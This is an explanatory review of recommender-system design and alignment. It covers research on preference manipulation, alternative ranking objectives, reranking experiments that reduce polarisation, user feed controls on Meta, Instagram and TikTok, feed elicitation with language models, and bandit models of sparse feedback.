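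The word "deliberate" is awkward here because the recommender that polarised its simulated users had no intentions, and the engineers of a real one might not know what it was doing. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison offers a possible substitute for intention. If a recommender would have chosen the same posts even if they had no effect on users' tastes, any change it causes is a side effect.

Ashton and Franklin judge a change in preferences by whether the user agrees to it. People care how their tastes develop. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. People also care what changes their tastes, and might accept a course of lessons but not a feed designed to wear them down. On this view, Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty is too crude because it also penalizes shifts that users welcome. A recommender should warn people before showing them something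 likely to change them, much as film classifications warn about content. It could also show users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

This would require the platform to predict how each video will affect each viewer, and current evidence is far from sufficient for that. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could get round the test by changing what people want to want.

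Edelman and colleagues would instead ask why the change happened. They distinguish between people who reconsider what is important and would endorse their new view after further deliberation, and people who drift because of pressure or manipulation. But the converted Bob would probably endorse his conversion too, so endorsement afterwards is weak evidence unless the reasons for it are also good. Seeking people's endorsement both before and after the change would be safer, but it would rule out much worthwhile education.

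Krueger and colleagues' approach is less ambitious and probably more practical. They would stop the recommender from pursuing gains that come from changing people, without rewarding it for keeping them the same. This avoids having to decide which tastes are better. It also addresses one difference between a platform and a good teacher, who does not profit from making pupils easier to please. Another difference is reach. The forum post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* uses Hardt and colleagues' term "performative power" for a firm's ability to change the people who use its system. A firm with more of this power can gain more by steering them.

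However, removing the recommender's incentive to change people's tastes would not prevent every unwelcome change. If each choice shifts a person's tastes towards the item chosen, people can drift towards harmful items even when the recommender is not rewarded for this.

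## Can a better objective make a recommender serve its users?

Platforms have been changing their recommenders' objectives for years, usually in response to one complaint at a time. Clickbait was among the first complaints, because a recommender that maximises clicks rewards headlines that exaggerate what the article contains. Engineers at companies including Yahoo and Facebook began to count dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list, since someone who returns after four seconds was probably disappointed.

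Dwell time catches only some clickbait, because an article that makes readers hunt for the answer also keeps them on the page. Facebook and the news app Flipboard also trained programs called classifiers to recognize clickbait, using examples that people had labelled. In 2021 Stray and colleagues reported that recommenders with such classifiers work better than those that rely on hand-designed measures alone.

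They call this practice values engineering, and it has three steps. Engineers identify a concept, such as clickbait. They turn it into labelled data and a classifier. Then they adjust the recommender, which they can do at several points:

- In training, they add the concept to the objective, so that the model learns to avoid clickbait as well as to predict clicks.
- At launch, they track how much clickbait people see and favour new versions that reduce it.
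- When serving the feed, they remove flagged items or move them down.

A recommender can also be designed around a good concept. Spotify has defined a playlist as "fair" if it includes artists at different levels of popularity, and Facebook similarly turned towards "meaningful social interactions" in 2018.

Stray and colleagues think values engineering has worked, but they criticise it as reactive. Engineers usually act once a problem is widespread, and each round of research, labelling and training takes months or years. A fix can also cause another problem, as when optimising for time spent instead of clicks reduces clickbait but may increase compulsive use. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect people like them, and they fix them according to their own moral views.

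### Asking a language model which video is worse

Language models could make the labelling step much faster. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo two items at a time and asked which was harmful. An item got a point whenever the model picked it, and neither got a point if both seemed harmless. The items with the most points went to the bottom of the list.

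The researchers tested this on simulated lists of 20 YouTube videos, using text descriptions. When half the videos in a list were harmful and the prompt included a few examples of harm, an average of 86% of the top five videos were harmless. The figure was 79% when the videos were ranked by scores from OpenAI's moderation tool.

A platform could use this method against a new dangerous stunt without first labelling thousands of videos. But 20 videos make 190 pairs, and the model compares each pair in both orders, which takes 380 comparisons. The 500 or so posts that Instagram scores would take almost 250,000. The method's values also depend on whoever writes the prompt, or on what the model learned in training.

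### Working backwards from "See less often"

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to learn from users how much each reaction reveals about what they value, instead of having engineers decide how to weight the reactions. They used three days of data on notifications recommending tweets to Twitter users.

In their model, each user either values a notification or does not, and nobody can observe which. The researchers therefore needed an anchor, one reaction whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. A like would have been a worse anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

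A hypothetical example shows how an anchor helps. Suppose users value half of their notifications, and click on 20% of all notifications but only 10% of those they mark "See less often". If the marked ones are typical of unwanted notifications, users must click on 30% of the wanted ones, since the two rates have to average 20%. Out of 100 notifications, they click on 15 wanted and 5 unwanted ones, so there is a 75% chance that a user values a notification they click on.

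However, this calculation can mislead, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is and only then press the button. If users had clicked on 30% of the notifications they marked, the same arithmetic would give a click rate of 10% for wanted ones, and a click would seem to be evidence that a notification was unwanted. One early version of the model made this mistake, lowering the probability of value after a click from 0.5 to 0.32.

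The final version takes into account that people who click are more likely to press the button. It then needs another way to estimate how often people click on things they don't want. The researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of them. The model produced these estimates, among others:

| What the user does | Probability that the user values the notification |
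|---|---|
| Opts out of notifications | 0 |
| Clicks on the notification | 0.65 |
| Watches the video | 0.77 |
| Follows a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
| Replies | 0.93 |
| Stays on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.95 |

The model also learned from combinations of behaviour, which a plain weighted sum of reactions cannot capture. The probability was 0.91 if someone opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, but only 0.64 if they clicked on it inside the app and stayed just as long.

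The random notifications are a weak point. If Twitter's algorithm had been built to attract clicks, people would click more on its choices than on random ones, and that difference would count as value in the model. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this.

Nadia, the viewer who regrets her outrage videos, would be a harder case for a model like this. She lingers on the clips and has never asked to see fewer of them, so the model would estimate that she values them. The anchor identifies what people reject, and she has no objection to the videos until the next morning. Milli and colleagues suggest checking such estimates against surveys, and against whether more users complain or leave. They published no results from such checks. They also deliberately reported no engagement figures, because a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by engagement alone.

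### Judging a feed by who comes back

Whether people return to a platform may reveal more about what they want than what they do during a single visit. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on the distinction between an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. They assume that both can bring a person back, but that the pull of an impulsive visit fades quickly, while a useful visit keeps drawing the person back for longer.

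Their model, a Hawkes process, resembles the ones seismologists use for aftershocks. Each visit temporarily raises the rate of further visits:

Visit rate = base rate + the sum, over past visits, of a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)

Here s is the time since a past visit. On average, that visit's impulsive pull triggers a₁ further visits and its usefulness triggers a₂. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂ respectively, with b₁ larger than b₂.

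Suppose an evening of celebrity gossip and an evening of piano lessons each trigger 0.4 further visits in total. The gossip triggers them only through impulse, with b₁ = 2 per day, and the lessons only through usefulness, with b₂ = 0.1 per day.

| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day from gossip | Extra visits per day from lessons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| One day | 0.108 | 0.036 |
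| One week | 0.000 | 0.020 |

A platform that counted only next-day returns would favour the gossip. Agarwal and colleagues instead fit a model to the whole pattern of each person's visits. They give every user two sets of numbers, one for the kinds of item that tempt them and one for the kinds they find useful, and look for the values that make the observed visits most likely. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, enough data can separate temptation from usefulness. The recommender then ranks items by usefulness alone.

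In simulations, this produced much more utility than ranking by engagement. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. That is a serious gap, because Allcott and colleagues found that phone habits can take weeks to fade, and the model would count a slowly fading habit as usefulness. It could also undervalue a video on how to fix a tap, since a viewer who has fixed the tap has no reason to come back.

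### Choosing the mix

An editor who already knows what balance of topics to offer does not need to infer it from clicks or return visits. The method of Kruse and colleagues, which nudges a newspaper's recommendations towards a chosen mix, requires no retraining. It multiplies the probability that a reader will choose an article by a simple weight:

Weight = target share of the topic / its current share

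Suppose crime makes up 40% of what the recommender favours across all readers and political news 20%, and the editor wants these shares reversed. Crime stories get a weight of 0.5 and political stories a weight of 2. For a reader with a 0.06 chance of choosing a certain crime story and a 0.02 chance of choosing a political one, the weighted scores are 0.03 and 0.04, so the political story moves ahead. For a reader keener on crime, with chances of 0.10 and 0.02, the scores are 0.05 and 0.04, so the crime story stays first. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much of the correction to apply.

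Kruse and colleagues compared this method with CaliRec, an older method that builds each list item by item to fit a target. CaliRec brought individual readers' lists far closer to the editors' mix, but the new method came closer across all readers together and used more of the available articles. With both dials at 0.5, 93% of the candidate articles appeared in at least one reader's top ten, compared with 85% for CaliRec.

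Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved predictions of what readers clicked on, while giving every topic an equal share generally made them worse. These results come from past data, and the researchers leave live trials to future work. The method also controls only what the labels record. If a newspaper files both a council report and a clip of a brawl at the council under "news", a higher target for news could promote either one.

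### A week with less hostility

Researchers have tested some new rankings on real users without a platform's help by having volunteers install a browser extension that rearranges the feed before they see it. The experiment on political hostility during the 2024 US election, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), used this method on X for ten days with 1,256 participants, all of them Democrats or Republicans.

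The details come from an earlier version of the paper, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts lower in the feed, and the other, with 529 people, added more of them. Both had control groups with unaltered feeds, and the changes began after three days of normal use.

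Participants in the first experiment saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group. Afterwards they felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, people saw 23% more hostile posts and felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the effect in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees.

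While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, on scales from 0 to 100. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts from anyone's feed because of possible concerns about censorship.

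### Five rankings for six months

The result of a one-week test of one change to one platform might not hold for longer periods, other changes or other platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the same election. They held a competition for ideas, picked three of the entries and added two rankings of their own. Each of the 9,386 participants got either one of the five rankings or the platforms' normal feeds.

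The main measure was affective polarisation, meaning how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
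| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model rated as valuable to both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets | −0.044 SD |

With all five combined, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees. They also became slightly more trusting of people in general. The researchers found no effect on well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

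The effects are small, and only 3,739 participants completed the final survey. With ten main outcomes, one might appear statistically significant by chance. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the result is similar to that of Piccardi and colleagues. By contrast, large experiments on Facebook and Instagram had tried chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources without reducing polarisation. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would also reach phones, where the extension did not work, and because journalists and politicians would adapt to what the ranking rewards. This is plausible, but an experiment with a browser extension can't test it.

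Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts that users did not follow. The researchers suggest that the news may have upset users, or that the new posts displaced ones they valued. Although Add News reduced polarisation the most, downranking toxic posts while promoting constructive ones looks more promising, because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience.

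### Why would a platform adopt one?

A company's obvious objection is that it would lose engagement. In the six-month experiment, the new rankings cut average active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume a platform has already found the best trade-off between its business and the public good. X's own ranking may not maximise time especially well, or X may be aiming at something else.

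The week-long experiment was less encouraging. In the 2024 version of the paper, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. None of the differences in engagement was significant, but engagement was lower on every measure. According to The Decoder's account of the published version, these people also spent less time on X.

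A small loss of engagement may not bring a matching loss of revenue. Stray and colleagues note in their 2022 synthesis that better-optimised content does not translate directly into revenue in many businesses. If satisfied users stay longer, a platform could even profit by serving them. The best evidence for this is still the 14-day test in *Retentive Relevance*, where using predicted survey answers raised retention.

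That argument works only for benefits users notice. People might stay with a service that wastes less of their time, but few will stay because it slightly reduces hostility between strangers. Lower polarisation mostly benefits other people, so a platform that gives up engagement to achieve it gets little in return. Regulation or public pressure may be needed there, even if improving user satisfaction is profitable.

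### Would competition help?

If users could choose between recommenders, they might leave the ones that served them badly. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, explored this with a toy society in which each user either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each when they interact, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy contacts who have more points.

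A user who is linked to a cheat can try to swap that contact for a new one, and the recommender suggests whom to link to. Carvalho measures engagement by these swaps and the good of society by the final number of cooperators. The two can conflict because satisfied users don't ask for new contacts. A recommender that keeps suggesting cheats therefore gets more requests, at least until everybody is cheating.

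Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise engagement, measured by swaps, and others to maximise cooperation. Those trained on engagement usually left few cooperators, except in a network of 30 users, where the best of them left about half the users cooperating. A bad objective can therefore produce tolerable results in one setting, which is a reason not to judge an objective by a single trial.

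Carvalho then let users switch recommenders by copying more successful contacts. Training was too slow for these networks of 1,000 users, so simple rules replaced the trained systems. The "aligned" recommender suggested cooperators at random, and the "engagement" one suggested any user at random. Some users had no recommender and found new contacts among their neighbours' neighbours.

| Recommenders at the start | Cooperators at the end |
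|---|---|
| All engagement | 6% |
| All aligned | 52% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 47% |
| 90% no recommender, 10% aligned | 36% |
| 90% no recommender, 10% engagement | 0% |

In the third row, the aligned recommender's share of users grew from 10% to 56%, and society did almost as well as if everyone had used it from the start. The engagement recommender failed to spread among people who had no recommender. Carvalho remarks that real engagement-driven recommenders must have gained their users through some other strategy.

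The aligned recommender competed only against one that picked people at random, so the result is weak evidence of how an aligned recommender would fare against one skilled at holding attention. The simulated users could also keep their contacts when they switched recommenders, whereas someone who leaves X usually loses the people they follow there. Carvalho also raises the possibility of a "bait-and-switch", in which a recommender serves its users well until most people have adopted it and then begins to exploit them.

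## Can users get the feed they want by asking for it?

A platform can also let users say what they want. Most large platforms have long had a "not interested" button. Since 2025, several have also let users name a topic or type a request in ordinary words.

### What the new controls accept

Leech's *How to train your algorithm* reports that in December 2025 Meta announced a test of a feature that acts on users' requests about their feeds on Threads, its text-based social network. The idea came from mock letters users had been posting that began "Dear Threads algo". A user writes a public post such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and their feed changes for three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) adds that reposting another person's request applies it to one's own feed. A later feature, "Your Algo", keeps requests private and lets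 people choose how long they last, from one day to one week, The Indian Express reports.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations. Users can ask for more or less of each topic, or add new ones. Instagram launched it for short videos in December 2025 (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025) and had extended it to the main feed by June 2026. Some posts now carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the interest behind them.

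TikTok's "Manage Topics" lets users adjust how often they see more than ten broad subjects, such as travel and sports. The settings can't remove a subject, according to TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025). Users can block content by listing keywords, and AI extends the filter to synonyms.

These controls mostly let users choose topics. Nadia, who regrets her nightly outrage videos, could ask for less politics, but she would also lose the local news she values. She can't use a topic list to ask for shorter visits either. Meta's *User Control* (2026) explains that the company's daily time limit is a separate tool that only sends a reminder.

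Users also can't see how much their requests affect their feeds. Meta did not disclose how it weighs a Dear Algo request against other signals, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, reviewed the controls on five platforms popular with teenagers and found nine common types, most of them quite limited. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* quotes Moy's conclusion that there is "little understanding" of how these tools alter feeds.

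A request on Threads expires, but what a user does can have a lasting effect. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that engaging with many of the requested posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. If Nadia asks for piano lessons and then scrolls past them to the outrage clips for three days, her viewing record remains after her request expires.

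### From a sentence to a ranking

In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Meta that turns users' requests into changes in ranking. They do not say that it runs Your Algorithm or Dear Algo, but the system shows how such a feature can work.

A user types, speaks or taps a request. A language model interprets it and updates a written profile of what the user wants more and less of, merging duplicates and removing contradictions. If the request names a new interest, the system looks for matching posts and adds some to those the ordinary recommender has found. A smaller language model then scores how well each post fits the profile, with negative scores for posts the user has asked to avoid. The system removes posts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest by a blend:

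Final score = α × fit with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The platform sets α between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for more cooking and less politics, and the system removes any post with a fit below −0.5. With invented numbers:

| Post | Fit | Predicted engagement | Final score if α = 0.5 | Final score if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Holiday photo | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
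| Political clip | −0.8 | 0.9 | Removed | Removed |

The political clip disappears at either setting, although it has the highest predicted engagement. The cooking video reaches the top only if α is large enough. A platform with a low α could therefore obey every request for less of something while barely responding to requests for more.

Requests also contain information that Meta's ordinary predictions miss. Xu and colleagues compared the existing model's predictions of how likely users were to press "Show less" on posts that fitted their profiles and on posts that didn't. The 90th percentiles of the two groups were almost the same, at 0.208 and 0.199. The new model correctly identified 79% of the posts that fitted and 99% of those that didn't, measured against labels that came mainly from other language models. It did nearly as well on 1,029 examples labelled by people.

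Meta then tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. Participants tapped short reasons that a language model had written for each post, such as a sub-topic or a style, but could not type or speak requests. Another group got the new buttons without the changes to ranking.

| Change from the normal feed | Buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
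| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.03% (not significant) | +0.16% |

The buttons alone attracted more taps but did not significantly improve the feed, which is unsurprising because nothing acted on the taps. Users would struggle to tell this version from the full system, though, because they see only the buttons. The gains from the full system are small, but they are averages over everyone in the test, including people who never tapped a reason. The people who did may have gained more.

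### An interview about the ideal feed

A system that follows instructions perfectly still needs good instructions, and Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that people struggle to give them. For example, someone who asks for a light-hearted feed may not have considered how much sarcasm they can tolerate until they see a sarcastic post.

The researchers asked 400 Americans to describe a feed for one purpose, such as sports or news. Half then answered questions from an interviewer run by GPT-5, a language model. The other half wrote a second description using written advice on what to consider.

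The interviewer asked what the feed was for, then which topics belonged in it, and finally which qualities made a post welcome or unwelcome, suggesting examples throughout. After each answer, participants rated that preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. One participant had first asked for news about their community without saying where it was. When the interviewer asked which city or region they meant, they said north-east Ohio.

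GPT-5 turned each interview into a specification that described which posts should score near 1, which should score 0, and several grades in between. It then searched 10,000 to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. It discarded irrelevant posts and scored the others against the specification, ignoring engagement. Participants saw the top 20 posts from their first description beside the top 20 from their second attempt, in random order.

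| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Description with written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

After the interview, people liked 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, up from 50% in their first one, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. The written advice made no significant difference, so the back-and-forth seems to have helped more than a reminder of what to think about. The interview took longer, but participants did not find it more mentally demanding.

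The interview may also have changed what participants wanted. Those who were interviewed rated even the posts from their first feed lower than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had made them more demanding. Many repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some pasted them in word for word. A platform that ran such interviews could influence users' answers through its choice of examples.

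An earlier version, tested on 102 people, had worked less well. Participants approved the specifications from their interviews, and they approved 67% of the posts in the resulting feeds, compared with 60% in their first feeds. But when they compared whole feeds, they were almost evenly split, with 40% preferring the interview version and 38% preferring the first.

Popowski and colleagues concluded that the interview had collected people's wishes without establishing which mattered most. One participant began by asking for positive posts that would help them grow and learn. The interview produced 170 words about fashion, and the participant preferred the first feed because it was more positive. A short description gives some wishes priority by leaving others out. If a specification lists ten wishes and the ranking treats them equally, the one the user cares about most counts for only a tenth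 of the score.

The researchers added the importance ratings to fix this problem, but they also rewrote the interviewer's instructions to avoid excessively narrow feeds, so the ratings may not fully explain the better result. The system still handles priorities poorly. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive, and a *Star Wars* fan got unrelated posts, probably because the extra requirements had ruled out most of the relevant ones. The system also scores each post separately, so it can't follow an instruction about the whole feed, such as "one or two political clips a day".

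Participants in the study may have guessed which feed had taken them more work and rated it generously. The study lasted a single session, so nobody knows whether they would still choose that feed a month later when tired.

### Steering by refusing

Users can also steer a recommender through their behaviour, for example by refusing to watch something they would enjoy. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead users must think for this to be worthwhile.

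Someone may want calm music while working but also love a certain singer, whose songs are distracting. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive system 1 decides how long to continue. The singer's songs keep people listening longer, so a platform that maximises engagement recommends the singer.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the listener each time and the singer is worth 8. By refusing the singer once, the listener gets nothing that time but shows the platform which kind of listener they are, and it recommends calm music from then on. Over five recommendations, always accepting the singer gives 5 × 8 = 40. Refusing once and then getting calm music gives 0 + 4 × 10 = 40. Refusing therefore pays only for someone who looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general:

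Horizon needed = value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

The listener has to look ten recommendations ahead if the singer is worth 9, but only two if the singer is worth 5. Steering is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, though the listener then loses less per song by failing to steer. A listener who is less patient than the formula requires accepts the singer every time, and the platform has no reason to change. The formula applies when enough other listeners want the singer that the platform recommends the singer by default.

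Suppose the listener also has a button that signals disinterest, which takes 1 unit of effort to press, and that people listen to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. The listener can press the button and still accept the singer just under half the time. If they accepted more than half the time, the platform would still get more listening by recommending the singer. The first recommendation is now worth about 8/2 − 1 = 3 to the listener instead of 0, and the horizon needed falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because the listener can signal disinterest without giving up all the enjoyment. An effortless button would reduce the horizon further, to 3.

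Shirali assumes that the platform understands these signals perfectly and acts on them at once. If the European Commission is right that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than explicit requests, pressing a button there will achieve much less.

### The horror fan who ignores good comedies

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) cites a laboratory experiment in which more than half of users consciously adapted their behaviour to influence a platform. The paper uses a simple model to work out how this affects the platform.

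The platform in their example recognises only three types of user: those who like horror films, those who like comedies and those who like both. Suppose a user enjoys 60% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If this user clicks on everything they enjoy, the platform classes them as liking both and shows equal numbers of each. Out of 100 recommendations, they enjoy and click on 30 horror films and 5 comedies. If they ignore even the comedies they would enjoy, the platform shows them 99% horror and they click on about 59 films, which is better for both the user and the platform.

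Cen and colleagues prove that in this example, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff if the platform keeps its method fixed. The result also holds in other cases where the user's and platform's interests are sufficiently aligned. It may not hold for a platform that earns most from videos its users regret.

When users choose their clicks to shape their feeds, the platform can mispredict the effects of a change. Imagine another user who likes many comedies but has been ignoring them to keep the feed consistent. The platform considers demoting toxic content, which would remove a lot of horror. It infers from its records that this user never clicks on comedies, so it predicts a loss of clicks and may drop the idea. But the user would start clicking on comedies after the change, and total clicks could rise. A live trial would reveal the mistake only if it lasted long enough for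 users to change their habits.

A more detailed model of users can also backfire, although a platform would normally expect more user types to improve its recommendations, or at least do no harm. Suppose the platform adds a fourth type whose clicks resemble those of the careful horror fan, but whose recommended feed includes many films the fan dislikes. If the fan ignores comedies, the platform will now recommend that feed. The fan has to find another way to steer the recommendations, and the best one left may involve fewer clicks than before.

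Platforms may respond by relying on signals that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post, but once users find out, they start controlling their pauses too. Cen and colleagues would rather have platforms remove the reason for this behaviour by offering a choice of algorithms and clear ways to give feedback. For example, someone who can ask for horror has less need to pretend to dislike comedies.

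### Who asks, and for what?

This is a good argument for explicit controls even from a platform's point of view, because honest clicks are more useful data. Controls also respect people's right to decide what they see, without the platform needing a theory of what is good for them.

But these controls help only people who use them. Xu and colleagues call this a key limitation of their system, since users who rarely give feedback mostly get the ordinary ranking. Instagram has been testing more prominent ways to open Your Algorithm, such as dragging down the home screen, but Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the tests leave out some of users' biggest requests. Platforms also have a commercial reason not to change the default. Leech reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said people use the app "a lot less" when the chronological feed is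 the default.

Users could save effort by adopting a feed that someone else has specified. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky's users have built tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. One patient person can write a good specification that thousands adopt, much as Threads users can repost a request. The adopters get a feed designed around someone else's priorities, but it may still suit them better than one designed around engagement.

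People may also ask for things that are bad for them. Popowski and colleagues worry that some will shut out the news or surround themselves with misinformation. They suggest that the system could recommend healthier feeds, but then its designers would again be deciding what is good for people. The requests in their study were mostly harmless. Participants were glad to avoid advertising links, self-promotion and a post about a sick dog. But they were paid to take part and were designing a feed for a stated purpose, which probably made their requests more sensible than usual. If the person with an eating disorder in Stray and colleagues' example asked for dieting videos, a system like Meta's would search for more of them and move them up the feed.

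## How can a well-meaning recommender still lead users to harmful content?

Two theoretical papers from 2024 describe how a well-meaning platform's recommender can promote harmful content that nobody requested. In one, the platform tries to show each user what that user values most, but it learns about users only when they react. In the other, the platform never recommends anything harmful, but its choices affect how often users pick harmful content elsewhere.

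### Learning from users who mostly stay silent

In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) consider a platform with the right objective. Any reaction it receives reveals how much the user valued the post, so impulsive clicks don't mislead it. But users often don't react at all.

The model is a multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown average payout, and pulls one arm at a time. The gambler should sometimes play the machine that has paid best so far and sometimes try others that might pay better. For a recommender, each arm is a piece of content, and pulling the arm means recommending it.

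Regret is the value lost by not always showing the best item. Suppose the best post is worth 0.7 to the user on average and another is worth 0.5. If the platform shows the worse post in 100 of 1,000 recommendations, its total regret is 100 × 0.2 = 20, or 0.02 per recommendation. A "no-regret" algorithm still makes mistakes, but its total regret grows more slowly than the number of recommendations. If it shows the worse post 200 times in 10,000, its total regret is 40, or 0.004 per recommendation.

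In the textbook version, the gambler sees a payout after every pull. Dai and colleagues instead give each post a feedback rate, f, the chance that the user visibly reacts when the platform shows it. This rate is separate from the post's value. People may value a science lesson without reacting to it, or reply angrily to something they dislike.

Two counts then describe how the platform treats a post. The arm pull count (APC) is the expected number of times the platform shows it. The feedback observation count (FOC) is the expected number of reactions the platform sees. The two are linked by a simple formula:

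FOC = f × APC

Suppose users value two posts about parking equally. One is a provocative rant with a feedback rate of 0.8, and the other is a permit guide with a rate of 0.2. If the platform shows each post 500 times, the rant gets 400 reactions and the guide gets 100. Although the platform treated the posts equally, an author who judges success by reactions will conclude that ranting works four times as well. Dai and colleagues worry that authors would respond by writing more incendiary posts. Reposts also spread such posts to other users, which could make the whole platform more hostile.

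If the platform shows a post more often when its feedback rate is higher, authors could gain viewers by changing a title or thumbnail to attract clicks, without improving anything else.

### More often, less often or equally often

Users value the rant and the guide equally, so showing either one more often than the other adds no regret. Minimising regret therefore doesn't determine how often each is recommended, which depends on how the algorithm handles missing feedback.

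Dai and colleagues take any good algorithm designed for users who always react and adapt it in three ways. Each time the original algorithm wants to try a post, the adapted version shows the post several times in a row. With a basic block of 20 showings, one trial of each parking post works out like this on average:

| Rule | Showings of the rant | Showings of the guide | Reactions to the rant | Reactions to the guide |
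|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show every post 20 times | 20 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Repeat until someone reacts | 1.25 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Show each post 20 × (1 + f) times | 36 | 24 | 28.8 | 4.8 |

The first rule treats the posts equally and uses blocks long enough that even the guide almost always gets a reaction. The second shows the guide more because the guide takes longer to get a reaction. The third shows the rant more. This third rule is contrived because it gives extra showings to the posts that need the fewest to get a reaction, and it requires the platform to know the feedback rates in advance. But it proves that an algorithm can favour provocative posts and still learn well.

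All three count as good algorithms because the extra showings raise regret only by a limited factor. For the second rule, this factor is at most 1 divided by the lowest feedback rate. For the other two, it also grows with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, slowly enough that regret per recommendation keeps shrinking.

Some algorithms don't fit any of these patterns. Dai and colleagues also adapted EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, and tried it on two simulated pairs of items. The pairs differed only in which item users preferred. Raising an item's feedback rate led the algorithm to show it more in one pair and less in the other. The objective was the same for both pairs, so an engineer could hardly have predicted this difference from it.

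Equalising how many reactions posts get is harder than equalising how often they are shown. A good algorithm must eventually show the best post almost every time. Over 10,000 recommendations, raising that post's feedback rate from 0.2 to 0.8 would therefore raise its reactions from nearly 2,000 to nearly 8,000. Dai and colleagues prove that no algorithm with low regret can avoid this effect of feedback rates in every case. The second rule can roughly equalise reactions among posts that are not the best, but only by showing those with lower feedback rates more often.

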